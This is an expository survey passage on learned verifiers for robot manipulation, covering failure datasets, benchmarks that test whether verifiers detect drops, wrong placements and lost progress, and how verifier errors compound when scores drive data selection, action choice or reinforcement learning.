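Failures on real robots can come from a human operator or from the robot's policy. The 5,000 failures in RoboMIND happened while people were steering the robots, and each has a written cause. Those failures may not resemble the ones a policy would make.

In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected a policy's own mistakes in simulation. They ran π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, on 85 tasks and kept all 124,354 attempts, of which 85,969 failed. For 29,500 of them, a Gemini model marked when each error happened, what kind it was and whether the robot recovered, and people checked and corrected some of the labels. Two human reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, while Gemini's labels matched the human reference 82.2% of the time.

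The progress labels count only steps that are complete and still valid:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{c_1}{N_1} + \frac{c_2}{N_2} + \cdots + \frac{c_P}{N_P}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the number of phases in the task, $N_1$ is the number of steps in the first phase, and $c_1$ is how many of those steps count at that moment. When the plate falls in attempt D, the pouring steps no longer count and the score drops.

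On these attempts, DenseReward's final score was higher for a random success than for a random failure only 64% of the time, compared with 75% for Robometer and over 99% for a verifier trained on this dataset. Staged failures apparently didn't prepare DenseReward well for a policy's own failures, although the change of simulator may also have reduced its accuracy.

Labels that name the failure may matter more than the failed videos themselves. Zhao and colleagues trained policies on five tasks with three different rewards, starting from a policy that succeeded 38.0% of the time. Success rose to 40.8% with the simulator's success test and to 40.0% with a verifier's scores for progress and success. It rose to 50.6% with a verifier that also predicted what had gone wrong and subtracted penalties for it. Both verifiers had trained on the same failed attempts, so the 10.6-point difference between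 them came from the extra labels and penalties.

A verifier trained on failures may still miss some. VLAC-Cut was trained on failures and recoveries. In Liang and colleagues' tests of how well verifiers detect lost progress, it balanced missed cases and false alarms better than the other specialised verifiers that used one camera, but it still missed most cases in which the robot undid something it had achieved, as in attempt D.

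### Comparing three verifiers with people

Tian and colleagues argue most directly for collecting bad behaviour. They tested ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5 as its VLM, and Robo-Dopamine on 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six real attempts that a person had scored. They say all three methods depend on general pretraining or constructed labels instead of real robot failures.

The team added up the verifier's scores for all frames of each attempt. Accuracy was the share of pairs of attempts, leaving out ties, that these totals put in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would give 0.5. The three verifiers reached 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low to mid 0.6s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to 0.52–0.62 for using tools.

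In one example from the team's own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three verifiers gave the attempt high scores.

Tian and colleagues blame the lack of failure data for these results, but other causes may contribute. Attempts at hard tasks may be more alike because most fail, and the study doesn't measure how well a second person would rank them. Adding up frame scores can also favour long attempts, since ten frames at 0.5 give the same total as five frames at 1. The results for hard tasks also come from less data, with 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks, compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks.

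### Showing GVL what failure looks like

To test the effect of failure data, Tian and colleagues added examples to GVL's prompt, with no retraining. They tried three versions:

1. Text: a language model summarised the evaluators' comments on a task into short descriptions of common failures.
2. Text and video: frames from real failed attempts accompanied the descriptions.
3. Text, video and scores: the prompt also gave a score for each frame of a bad attempt, so that GVL could see when and how far to lower its own.

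Text alone made little difference. Adding video improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures such as grabbing the wrong object are easy to see. For pouring and tool use, accuracy improved clearly, by about 10%, only with the frame-by-frame scores. This suggests that GVL's errors came more from failing to recognise spills in video and lower the score enough than from lacking the information that spills are bad.

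GVL generated those frame scores. For each pair of attempts, the team ran GVL ten times and added up each attempt's frame scores in each run. They kept a run whose totals agreed with the evaluator's preference and used its scores for the worse attempt as the example. The evaluator only chose between the two attempts, so the timing and size of every penalty came from GVL.

This is a weak filter. If GVL's scores were random, each run would agree with the person half the time, and at least one of the ten would agree in 99.9% of pairs. A run can also rank the attempts correctly while scoring the wrong moments, for example by lowering the score while the robot lifts the cup and raising it during the spill. The improvement suggests that the selected scores were useful on average, but not that each penalty was in the right place.

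The examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show that failures on one task help a verifier judge another. The experiment didn't include a version with an equal number of successful videos, and GVL was already known to benefit from examples in its prompt, so some of the gain may come from seeing the task done at all.

### A verifier trained only on successes

The best evidence that a verifier doesn't need to see failures comes from *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Its verifier learned from egocentric video in EgoDex and robot recordings in Open X-Embodiment, all treated as successes. It predicts how the scene should change over the next half second if the task is going well, then compares that prediction with what happened.

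A fixed network turns each image into a set of numbers. Let $u$ be the actual change in those numbers and $v$ the predicted change. Leaving out small constants and the final limits on the score, the reward is

$$m = \frac{\min(\lVert u\rVert, \lVert v\rVert)}{\max(\lVert u\rVert, \lVert v\rVert)}, \qquad r = m\cos(u, v) - 0.3\,(1 - m)$$

The cosine measures whether the scene changed in the right direction, and $m$ measures whether it changed by the right amount. A perfect match scores 1, a change in the right direction but half as large scores 0.35, and no change scores −0.3. In attempt C, the prediction should include nuts moving towards the plate, so the score should fall when none come out. A few stray nuts in attempt B might hardly affect the score, because they alter only a small part of the image. A good but unusual way of pouring could also score badly.

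On 400 real recordings, the verifier scored a random success above a random failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer, whose training data includes failures. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a policy. A verifier could therefore do well partly by recognising whether a person or a policy was controlling the robot.

A second test avoids this problem by using RoboArena attempts, all of which were made by policies. In low-rated attempts, Dream2Reward scored 74.5% of the steps below its typical level for the task, compared with 41.3% for Robometer. Policies guided by Dream2Reward's scores succeeded in 69 of 200 real trials, compared with 56 with Robometer and 34 without guidance. The gain over no guidance is clear, but the difference from Robometer could be due to chance.

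Dream2Reward is evidence against the claim that every verifier must train on failures. It also suggests that unjudged egocentric video can contribute to a useful verifier, although the study doesn't separate the video's effect from that of the robot recordings. But testing whether the method worked still required failed attempts.

### Are there cheaper or safer substitutes?

General pretraining hasn't solved failure detection, even though VLMs have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet. Tian and colleagues argue that such footage rarely shows robots and doesn't record how much people would mind each mistake. Newer models do strengthen the case for relying on pretraining. In Liang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 score of 0.37 for detecting lost progress, compared with 0.27 for VLAC-Cut, but it still missed about three quarters of the cases.

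Another proposal is to have verifiers estimate their own uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to a person. Tian and colleagues answer that successes alone aren't enough to measure how often a verifier gives false credit. Suppose a team sets a threshold that 95% of successes pass. The proportion of failures that also pass could be 5% or 80%, and the team can find out only by testing the verifier on failures. Measuring this rate takes far fewer examples than training a verifier. If 10 out of 100 varied failures pass, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 18%, at least for failures of the same kinds.

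Better sensors and checkable rules could help too, but Tian and colleagues don't think that either removes the need for failure data.

The objection about danger is partly right, because nobody should have a robot spill boiling water on people to gather training data. But ordinary failures happen whenever someone tests a policy, and keeping the data takes little extra work. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) releases 3,118 attempts from routine tests of seven policies on 12 tasks, 2,288 of them failures. The release includes a version in Robometer's training format.

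Routine tests will produce many missed grasps and few serious accidents. A laboratory can stage some of these accidents safely, for instance by using a plastic plate for attempt D. Tian and colleagues suggest using simulators for more dangerous behaviour, but warn that simulators handle complex physics and rare events poorly. For hazards that are difficult to stage or simulate, such as spilling boiling water near a person, a fixed limit on what the robot may do is probably safer than a verifier trained without examples of the accident.

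## How well do learned verifiers tell good work from bad?

Tian and colleagues compared verifiers with people's rankings of whole attempts. Newer benchmarks also label what happened at each moment, so they can test whether a verifier's score falls when the robot drops something or undoes its own work. One measure that many papers report can't test this.

### A clock gets a perfect score

Value-order correlation (VOC) is the "match with time order" in the earlier comparisons. It measures whether later frames of a successful video get higher scores:

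$$\text{VOC} = \text{corr}\big((r_1, \dots, r_T),\ (1, \dots, T)\big)$$

Liang and colleagues measure how closely the verifier's scores follow a straight line, with 1 being a perfect match. The score for frame $t$ is $r_t$.

Liang and colleagues also calculated the VOC of a clock that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time. It scored 1.000, higher than every verifier they tested.

VOC can penalise a verifier for correctly lowering its score during a mistake, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. For example, the person's six scores for attempt B in the earlier table, which dip at the spill, have a straight-line correlation of 0.95 with time, while a clock would get 1.

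A verifier with a very low VOC probably isn't tracking progress on the task, because its scores don't rise during successful attempts. But a high VOC is only weak evidence that a verifier can detect bad work.

### What RRM-Bench-1K tests

In November 2026 Liang and colleagues introduced RRM-Bench-1K, which has 1,117 videos of five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks with real robots, so the failures are the policies' own mistakes. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt, and some videos pair an attempt with a narrower instruction, so there are far fewer separate attempts than videos. There are probably under 220, since Liang and colleagues describe 73 attempts as over a third of the total.

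For each task, the team wrote down what earns credit and whether the robot can lose that credit later. For example, a placed object may have to stay in place, while a required action still counts after the robot moves on. The team used models to estimate when events such as drops and completions happened, and annotators checked these estimates against the video and added any events that were missed. A program then turned the events into a progress score for each moment.

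The benchmark has four tests, each for a situation where the usual signs of success are misleading. Attempts C and D match two of these situations.

| Test | Example from the benchmark | Example with the nuts | What a good verifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | the robot presses a switch, but it doesn't flip | attempt C: the robot tilts the cup, but nothing comes out | score it below an attempt that worked |
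| Broken constraint | the robot puts a product in the wrong basket | the robot pours the nuts onto the wrong plate | score it below an attempt that followed the instruction |
| Achievement later lost | the robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | attempt D: the plate falls after a clean pour | lower the score when the loss happens |
| Hidden view | the camera shows a drawer's front but not what the robot put inside | the arm blocks the view of the plate | report that it can't tell |

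Liang and colleagues tested 27 verifiers:

- Nineteen specialised verifiers: Robometer-4B, RoboReward-4B, FLORA's reward model (27B), VLAC (2B and 8B), VLAC-Cut (30B), RynnValue (4B and 8B), ProcVLM-2B, PRIMO-R1-7B, SOLE-R1-8B, Large Reward Models (8B), Robo-ValueRL, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B, GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Robo-Dopamine (3B, 8B and the 4B and 8B previews of version 2.0). The numbers give the parameters in billions.
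- Seven general-purpose VLMs: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.
- Jev 1.14, a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort and the other general-purpose VLMs at medium, so higher settings might give better results.

### Ranking finished attempts

The best verifiers are fairly good at judging how an attempt ended. Liang and colleagues tested this on the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, checking whether the most complete attempt received the highest final score. It did 85% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol, 82% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and 75% with both FLORA and Jev, compared with 44% for a random choice. The differences among these four amount to no more than about three tasks, so they could be chance, but all four clearly did better than random.

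Final scores were also useful for filtering out incomplete attempts. When the team kept the tenth of attempts that each verifier scored highest, all of those kept using Robometer were fully complete, compared with 93% for RoboReward, 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 47% for a random selection. A tenth is at most about 22 attempts, so the gaps between the verifiers amount to only a few attempts. The filter also pooled different tasks, so a verifier could do well partly by giving high scores to easy tasks.

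A harder test used 34 failed attempts, taken from the first two tests, that look like successes in some way. The team counted a failure as falsely credited if its final score reached the median score of completed attempts at the same task. Random scores would falsely credit about half of the failures.

| Verifier | False credit |
|---|---|
| FLORA | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer, GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% |
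| Claude Opus 5.5, Jev | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

FLORA's 3% is one attempt out of 34, so its true rate could be as high as about 15%. The gap between the first four rows and the last three matters more. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised verifier at detecting lost progress with one camera, but it rejected these failures no better than random scores did.

TOPReward is probably better than its result suggests. The benchmark rescaled the model's scores within each video, which makes attempts hard to compare, whereas TOPReward's developers use the unscaled probabilities to detect success.

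### Scoring each moment

Liang and colleagues also compared each verifier's scores with the labels at one-second intervals. They kept the 17,381 intervals in which the labelled progress changed, of which 1,702 showed a fall and the rest a rise.

Two numbers describe how well a verifier detects these falls. Precision is the share of reported falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the verifier reported. The F1 score combines them:

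$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if both numbers are high. The best result with one camera was 0.366, for GPT-6.1 Sol. The team queried each general-purpose VLM in two ways. In the first, they showed it the whole sequence of frames and asked for a percentage for each frame. In the second, they showed it two neighbouring frames and asked whether progress had risen or fallen. The counts below are approximate.

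| Query to GPT-6.1 Sol | Real falls found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 415 | 150 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Two frames at a time | 600 | 1,250 | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |

When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the whole sequence, most of the drops in task progress it reported were real, but it missed three quarters of the real drops. When given two frames, it found more drops but raised about two false alarms for each one it found. The other six VLMs showed the same trade-off. The benchmark leaves out intervals in which progress didn't change, so a monitor on a robot in operation would probably raise even more false alarms.

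These scores are easier to interpret next to rules that ignore the video. Because 90.2% of the changes were upward, a rule that always answers "rising" is right 90.2% of the time. None of the 27 verifiers reached that accuracy, and the best managed 86.5%. The rule is useless for detecting mistakes, so Liang and colleagues also averaged the F1 scores for rises and falls, which gives it

$$\frac{0.948 + 0}{2} = 0.474$$

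Even on this measure, the rule beat nine of the 18 specialised verifiers the team tested with one camera. The opposite rule, always answering "falling", would have an F1 of 0.18 for falls, and five of the 18 verifiers scored lower.

The next table shows how much a verifier's apparent quality can depend on the measure. Kendall's τ measures how well the final scores ranked attempts at the same task.

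| Verifier, one camera | VOC | Kendall's τ for endings | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| FLORA | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

RoboReward had one of the higher VOCs among the specialised verifiers but the lowest F1. Its grade, on a scale of 1 to 5, stayed the same in 73% of the intervals, so it is poorly suited to detecting a spill as it happens, but it can still sort finished recordings.

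Most specialised verifiers had the opposite problem. When a robot was making progress, the typical verifier reported that progress was falling a quarter of the time. Using such scores as rewards would often penalise a robot for making progress.

### Which setbacks do verifiers miss?

The 1,702 falls have different causes, and some are much harder to recognise than others.

| Cause of the fall | Number | Share that verifiers found |
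|---|---|---|
| A failed try, such as a missed grasp | 863 | not reported separately |
| A drop or failed release | 704 | 12–39% for VLMs given the whole sequence |
| Loss of something already achieved | 66 | 68% for Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B), 55% for Robometer, 15% for VLAC-Cut, none for RoboReward |
| Placement in the wrong location | 54 | 0–6% for VLMs given the whole sequence, and at most half for any specialised verifier |
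| An action without its effect | 15 | not reported separately |

Wrong placements are hard for verifiers to detect because the movement looks correct. In one attempt, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, but the progress score from Claude Opus 5.5 still rose to full. Of the nine verifiers the paper plots for this attempt, only VLAC-Cut gave a final score near zero. A dropped object looks like a setback whatever the instruction was, but to detect a wrong placement, a verifier has to check the basket against the instruction.

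The first row of the table makes the overall results hard to interpret. The labelled score rises somewhat while the robot attempts something, then drops back if the attempt fails. If a verifier raises its score only once the grasp succeeds, its score stays unchanged through a failed attempt, and the benchmark counts this as a miss. That seems harsh, so an F1 of 0.366 may understate how well GPT-6.1 Sol recognises real setbacks.

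This problem doesn't arise when a robot loses something it had already achieved, because a good verifier should already have given credit for it. The results are better for these losses, but the 66 falls come from only seven attempts. The 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which found the most, also reported a fall in about a third of all intervals, so it was bound to find some by chance.

In one of these attempts, which closely resembles attempt D, the robot put books on a shelf and then knocked the shelf over. Scores from five of the nine plotted verifiers dropped to 0.05 or below, FLORA's stayed near 0.5, and those from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the accident. In another, which resembles C, the robot made a watering motion without watering the plant. Scores from six of the nine verifiers stayed the same or rose afterwards.

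### When the camera can't see the result

The fourth test compared videos of the same attempt from different cameras. When a camera showed only part of the evidence, or none of it, 24 of 26 verifiers became worse at telling rises from falls. In one successful attempt, the robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the front-camera video a final score of 1.00, but gave 0.04 to the video from a wrist camera that missed the placement. Filtering data by the wrist-camera score would discard a good recording.

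None of the verifiers could report that the view showed too little. For 22 videos that showed nothing useful about the task, the team again asked the VLMs about pairs of frames. Six of the seven labelled 55% to 99% of the changes "rising".

This is partly a limitation of the test, because the prompt for pairs of frames told the VLMs to choose between rising and falling even when the evidence was ambiguous. A general-purpose VLM can presumably answer "I can't tell" if the prompt allows it. When the VLMs scored the whole sequence, their scores stayed almost constant, which is a reasonable response to an uninformative video. But a constant score could mean either that the plate is hidden or that nothing is happening on it.

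More cameras helped some verifiers a lot. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments in 205 clips, its F1 for falls rose from 0.348 with one camera to 0.514 with three synchronised cameras. With all three views, it also did better than a majority vote of its single-camera answers, so it seems to have combined information from the views. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved too, but their single-camera results may have been unusually poor because the team put the same picture in all three image inputs. FLORA, which received the three views tiled into one image, didn't improve.

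### Changing the words of the instruction

A verifier should give a recording the same score when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 real-robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases replaced words, some changed the grammar and others described the action or goal differently. For an instruction to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate, one example would be "tip the cup so that the nuts land on the plate."

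Paraphrasing often substantially changed the progress scores of general-purpose VLMs, and it could change the verdict on the same video from failure to success. More distant paraphrases caused larger changes, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably solved the problem. Verifiers trained on robot recordings were much more stable.

Some of that stability may arise because the scores depend little on the instruction. Liang and colleagues compared scores for a full task with scores for a narrower instruction that the robot had already completed. The narrower instruction should score higher, and it did in 68% to 90% of 322 comparisons for VLMs that scored the whole sequence, but in only 29% to 38% for the four versions of Robo-Dopamine. A test of paraphrases should therefore also include instructions with a different meaning, because a verifier whose scores didn't depend on the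 instruction at all would handle the paraphrases perfectly.

How much paraphrasing matters depends on how the scores are used. If a new wording raises the scores of all attempts equally, their ranking doesn't change, but more failures will pass a fixed threshold for success. A team can reduce the problem by averaging the scores for several wordings, which takes several times as much computation. A large spread between those scores would also suggest that a person should check the video.

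### Mistakes, hesitation and retries

Robots sometimes make mistakes during a task and still complete it. Wang, Niu and colleagues built the ReSTEP dataset for such cases. It has 3,156 episodes, or about 15.7 hours, of one type of robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. All the episodes end in success, but 263 contain mistakes such as empty grasps and drops. Annotators marked the frames in which each mistake happened.

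The target score rises steadily through each stage of the task and falls during a mistake. If progress was rising by $\alpha$ per frame, stood at $v$ when the mistake began, and the mistake lasts $L$ frames, the target falls by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame. It then rises again towards the end of the stage. For example, if the robot was gaining 2 points per second, a three-second mistake would lower the target from 60 to 54.

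This rule lets a verifier learn from real mistakes, but the size of the drop depends on how long the mistake lasted, not how serious it was. Dropping a bottle is penalised as much as briefly fumbling it if both take the same time. The drop is therefore a questionable measure of execution quality, although it may be good enough to show when something went wrong.

The paper's own verifier, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames. On the bottle task, its average error was 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.5 for SARM. SARM ordered the moments slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959. Both verifiers were trained on these same tasks with labelled stages, so the small errors don't show how well the verifiers would do on a new task.

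Average error is also a poor measure of how well a verifier detects mistakes. Mistakes make up only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle data, so a verifier could miss them all and still have a low average error. Only one of the 196 parcel test episodes contained a mistake. Reporting the error separately for frames marked as mistakes would be more informative.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, also argue that tests that use only expert demonstrations are incomplete. Their Suboptimal-Value-Bench contains 800 imperfect attempts, including hesitation and retries, with individual frames labelled by humans. The score should stay level while a robot hesitates, so a score based only on elapsed time fails because it keeps rising. Retries are harder, since the score should fall when the first try fails and rise again only if the next one makes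 progress.

Their verifier builds on a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change. It had the best results on both expert and imperfect attempts. A website that collects benchmark results lists the verifier from Wang, Li and colleagues as scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on VOC for expert demonstrations and 0.75 to 0.79 on a related measure for retries. These second-hand figures suggest that retries are still harder to judge than expert demonstrations, even for a verifier designed to handle retries.

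### Does a score of 60 always mean the same thing?

A verifier can rank attempts correctly and still give them the wrong scores. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in late November on 1,101 attempts and clips from 90 tasks. Of the attempts and clips, 60% were unsuccessful. Models scored every frame using a written rubric for each task, and people checked and corrected the scores. Verifiers then had to place each ending in the right third of the scale (failure, partial success or success).

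| Verifier | Endings in the right third | Average error per frame, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% | 12.0 |
| Yuheng-27B | 78.7% | 9.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 73.1% | 21.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 57.3% | 18.5 |
| FLORA | 56.7% | 19.1 |
| Robometer-4B | 54.6% | 22.9 |

Always answering "failure" would be right 49.9% of the time, so the last three rows are surprisingly poor. FLORA and Robometer did well in Liang and colleagues' tests of finished attempts, but those tests compared scores with one another, while this one requires the score itself to be right. This test also includes 259 videos of successful attempts, cut off halfway through, which both verifiers tended to score too highly.

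The comparison gives Yuheng, the paper's own verifier, an advantage because its training labels came from the same rubric process as the test labels. Yuheng also received several frames from a successful demonstration, each labelled with a percentage of progress. GPT-6 Astra received the same frames and Robo-Dopamine received the first and last, while the other three had only the instruction.

Yuheng's results depend on more than its reference frames. Liu and colleagues trained another version with the same design and reference frames but with $t/T$ labels from successful attempts. It placed 50.6% of endings correctly, and its average error was 24.6 points. The better version also learned from failed and mediocre attempts, so the improvement came from some combination of better labels and more varied behaviour. It used 16,321 recordings, compared with more than a million in Robometer's dataset.

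Yuheng was still less accurate on failed attempts than on successful ones. Liu and colleagues tested whether the verifier could tell which of two moments from the same attempt showed more progress, or whether they were about equal. Yuheng was right 80.9% of the time for successful attempts and 69.4% for unsuccessful ones, compared with 81.5% and 66.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

The reference frames can also come from a person. In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues labelled four frames of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate as 0%, 33%, 66% and 100%. Yuheng then scored three robot attempts at the same task. The two successful attempts ended with scores of 97.6% and 90.1%. In the failed attempt, the score rose to 42.3% as the robot grasped the cucumber and fell to 1.1% after the robot dropped it. Three attempts are far too few to show how often this works. If it works in larger tests, someone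 could turn a recording of a person into a scale for judging robots by labelling a few frames.

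## What happens when robots are trained or steered by these signals?

Benchmarks score attempts that have already happened. Once the scores influence what a robot does next, a verifier's mistakes can make bad behaviour more common. Liang and colleagues argue that the more strongly a system optimises against a verifier, the more accurate the verifier needs to be. The four uses of a verifier differ a lot in how strongly they optimise against it.

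| Use | How hard the system searches for a high score |
|---|---|
| Stopping or asking for help | not at all: it compares one score with a threshold |
| Selecting or labelling data | it sorts a fixed set of recordings |
| Choosing actions | it takes the best of several candidates, many times per attempt |
| Training | it makes thousands of new attempts and reinforces the ones that score well |

Suppose a verifier gives attempt D full marks because it fails to detect a falling plate. If four of 200 stored recordings are like D and a team keeps the best 100 for a policy to imitate, at most four of those 100 show a falling plate, so the error makes little difference. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes new attempts, and those like D earn a high reward, so the next batch contains more of them. Training reinforces the behaviour in this way when the verifier makes the same error each time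 the behaviour occurs. Random errors do less harm, because an attempt that scores too highly by luck probably won't do so again.

### Raising an alarm

SAFE, a failure detector described in Liang and colleagues' survey, is a small network that takes a VLA's internal activations as input while the robot works. It is trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures and outputs a running failure score $s_t$. It raises an alarm when the score first exceeds a threshold $\eta_t$.

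A detector can use a policy's internal numbers to spot trouble before it becomes visible, but developers have to refit it for every new policy. Sentinel, another monitor, asks a general-purpose VLM whether the robot will finish in time, so it works with any policy.

SAFE's developers set the threshold using successful attempts and a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the method records the highest failure score in each of $n$ successful attempts that the detector didn't train on. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successes, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of those peaks, with

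$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 39 successes and a 5% limit, $k$ is 38, so the threshold is the second-highest peak. If the next success comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among all 40, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

This guarantee covers only false alarms, and only under familiar conditions. A detector that always output zero would satisfy it and miss every failure. Even a useful detector can interrupt many successful attempts. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches half of the failures will raise about five real alarms and four or five false ones.

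An alarm can also call a person to take over, as in ThriftyDAgger. Wan and colleagues describe two related methods. AIM learns to estimate when a person would intervene and asks for help then. Its developers tested it in simulated driving and navigation. Sirius-Fleet monitors a group of working robots with models that predict failures, and relaxes its thresholds as the robots' policies improve.

Errors in these systems can still affect later training, even though the systems don't search for high scores. If the monitor never reacts to a plate near the edge of the table, nobody takes over and the policy gets no corrections for that situation. If people reviewed a random sample of the attempts that raised no alarm, they would find some of these gaps.

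### Removing demonstrations that a robot can't copy

Demo-SCORE selects demonstrations according to how well the robot does when it imitates them. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start with demonstrations that all succeeded, then proceed as follows:

1. They train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. They run versions of the policy saved at several points in training and record which attempts succeed.
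3. For each version except the last, a small network learns to predict from the robot's own position readings whether a moment comes from a successful attempt. The last version's attempts decide which network to use.
4. That network scores every moment $s_t$ of each demonstration. The team keeps a demonstration if its average exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(\text{success} \mid s_t) > \gamma$$

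5. They train a new policy on the demonstrations that remain.

On four real tasks with 30 trials each, success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, averaging almost 30. In a simulated task with several mixtures of demonstrations, the average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. It still reached 92.0% with only ten attempts from each version of the policy except the last, fewer than 100 attempts in total.

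The method mostly discarded strawberry-picking demonstrations that approached the fruit from above, and marker-pen demonstrations that gripped the edge of the cap. People steering the robot had succeeded with these movements, but the policy could rarely repeat them. A verifier that graded the videos by outcome would mark them all as successes, so footage with success labels would not have been enough to identify them.

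Even this mild form of selection can fail if the network learns quirks of one set of attempts. On one mixture, success fell from 94.5% to 81.3% when the team skipped the check against another version of the policy. The method also needs an initial policy that sometimes succeeds, and it narrows the range of situations in the data. Chen, Lessing and colleagues therefore recommend it for the final stage of training rather than for pretraining.

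### Keeping weak demonstrations and labelling them

Discarding a poor demonstration also loses whatever was good in it. π0.7 keeps such recordings and, besides the quality and mistake labels, gives the policy the length of each episode to the nearest 500 steps. At run time, Ai and colleagues ask for an episode length shorter than those of about 85% of the recordings of that task. Training sometimes hides the labels, so the policy also learns to act without them.

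To test the labels, the team sorted recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed. They trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without the labels. Performance kept improving as the team added weaker recordings with labels, but adding data without labels could make the policy worse. Each pair of models learned from the same episodes, so this is good evidence that the judgements added information the recordings lacked.

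The system can also exaggerate what the labels ask for, through a technique called classifier-free guidance. If $m$ stands for the labels, the policy chooses actions roughly in proportion to

$$\pi(a \mid m)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid m)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2 in π0.7. Suppose a movement is twice as likely with the label "quality 5" as without any label. With $\beta = 1.7$, guidance multiplies its weight by a further 3.2. That helps if the label is right. But if annotators often give a 5 to fast pours that nearly spill, guidance makes those pours more common too. Amin and colleagues warn that strong guidance can produce aggressive movements.

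### Choosing the best of several actions

A verifier can also improve a policy without retraining it. The policy proposes several actions, the verifier scores them and the robot carries out the best one. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, first measured how much a perfect choice could help. They took 1,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and generated up to 10,000 candidate actions for each. They then measured the error $e$ between the person's action and the closest of $k$ candidates. It followed an approximate power law:

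$$\log e \approx \log a + b \log k$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For OpenVLA, an open VLA, 10,000 candidates reduced the error by 59.3%. If the law held exactly from the first candidate onwards, each doubling would reduce the error by about 6.5%.

This curve assumes a verifier that has access to the person's action. With such a verifier, choosing from just over 100 completely random actions beat OpenVLA's first choice. The curve therefore shows that the candidates include good actions, but not that a learned verifier can find them.

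RoboMonkey's actual verifier is a VLM with 7 billion parameters. It learned from 20 million pairs of actions, labelled by which action was closer to the demonstrated one, so no person had to judge them. In simulation, it raised OpenVLA's average success rate by 9 percentage points to 47.5%. On a real robot, the success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose by 25 points, with 40 trials per method. The whole system made about 1.5 decisions per second, which is slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

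The same simulated tests included V-GPS, a verifier that ranks actions by predicted future reward. OpenVLA did worse with V-GPS than on its own. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the candidates' scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and quality varies with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $m_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal numbers, the chosen action is better than an average candidate by

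$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_K$$

The table gives this gain in units of $\sigma$.

| Candidates | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 10 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 100 | +1.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

More candidates increase the benefit of a good verifier and the damage from a bad one. A verifier's scores could correlate positively with success on the tasks it trained on, but negatively when it is used with another policy or robot. It would be sensible to measure this correlation on a few dozen real attempts before adding more candidates.

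### Verifying that an action fits the instruction

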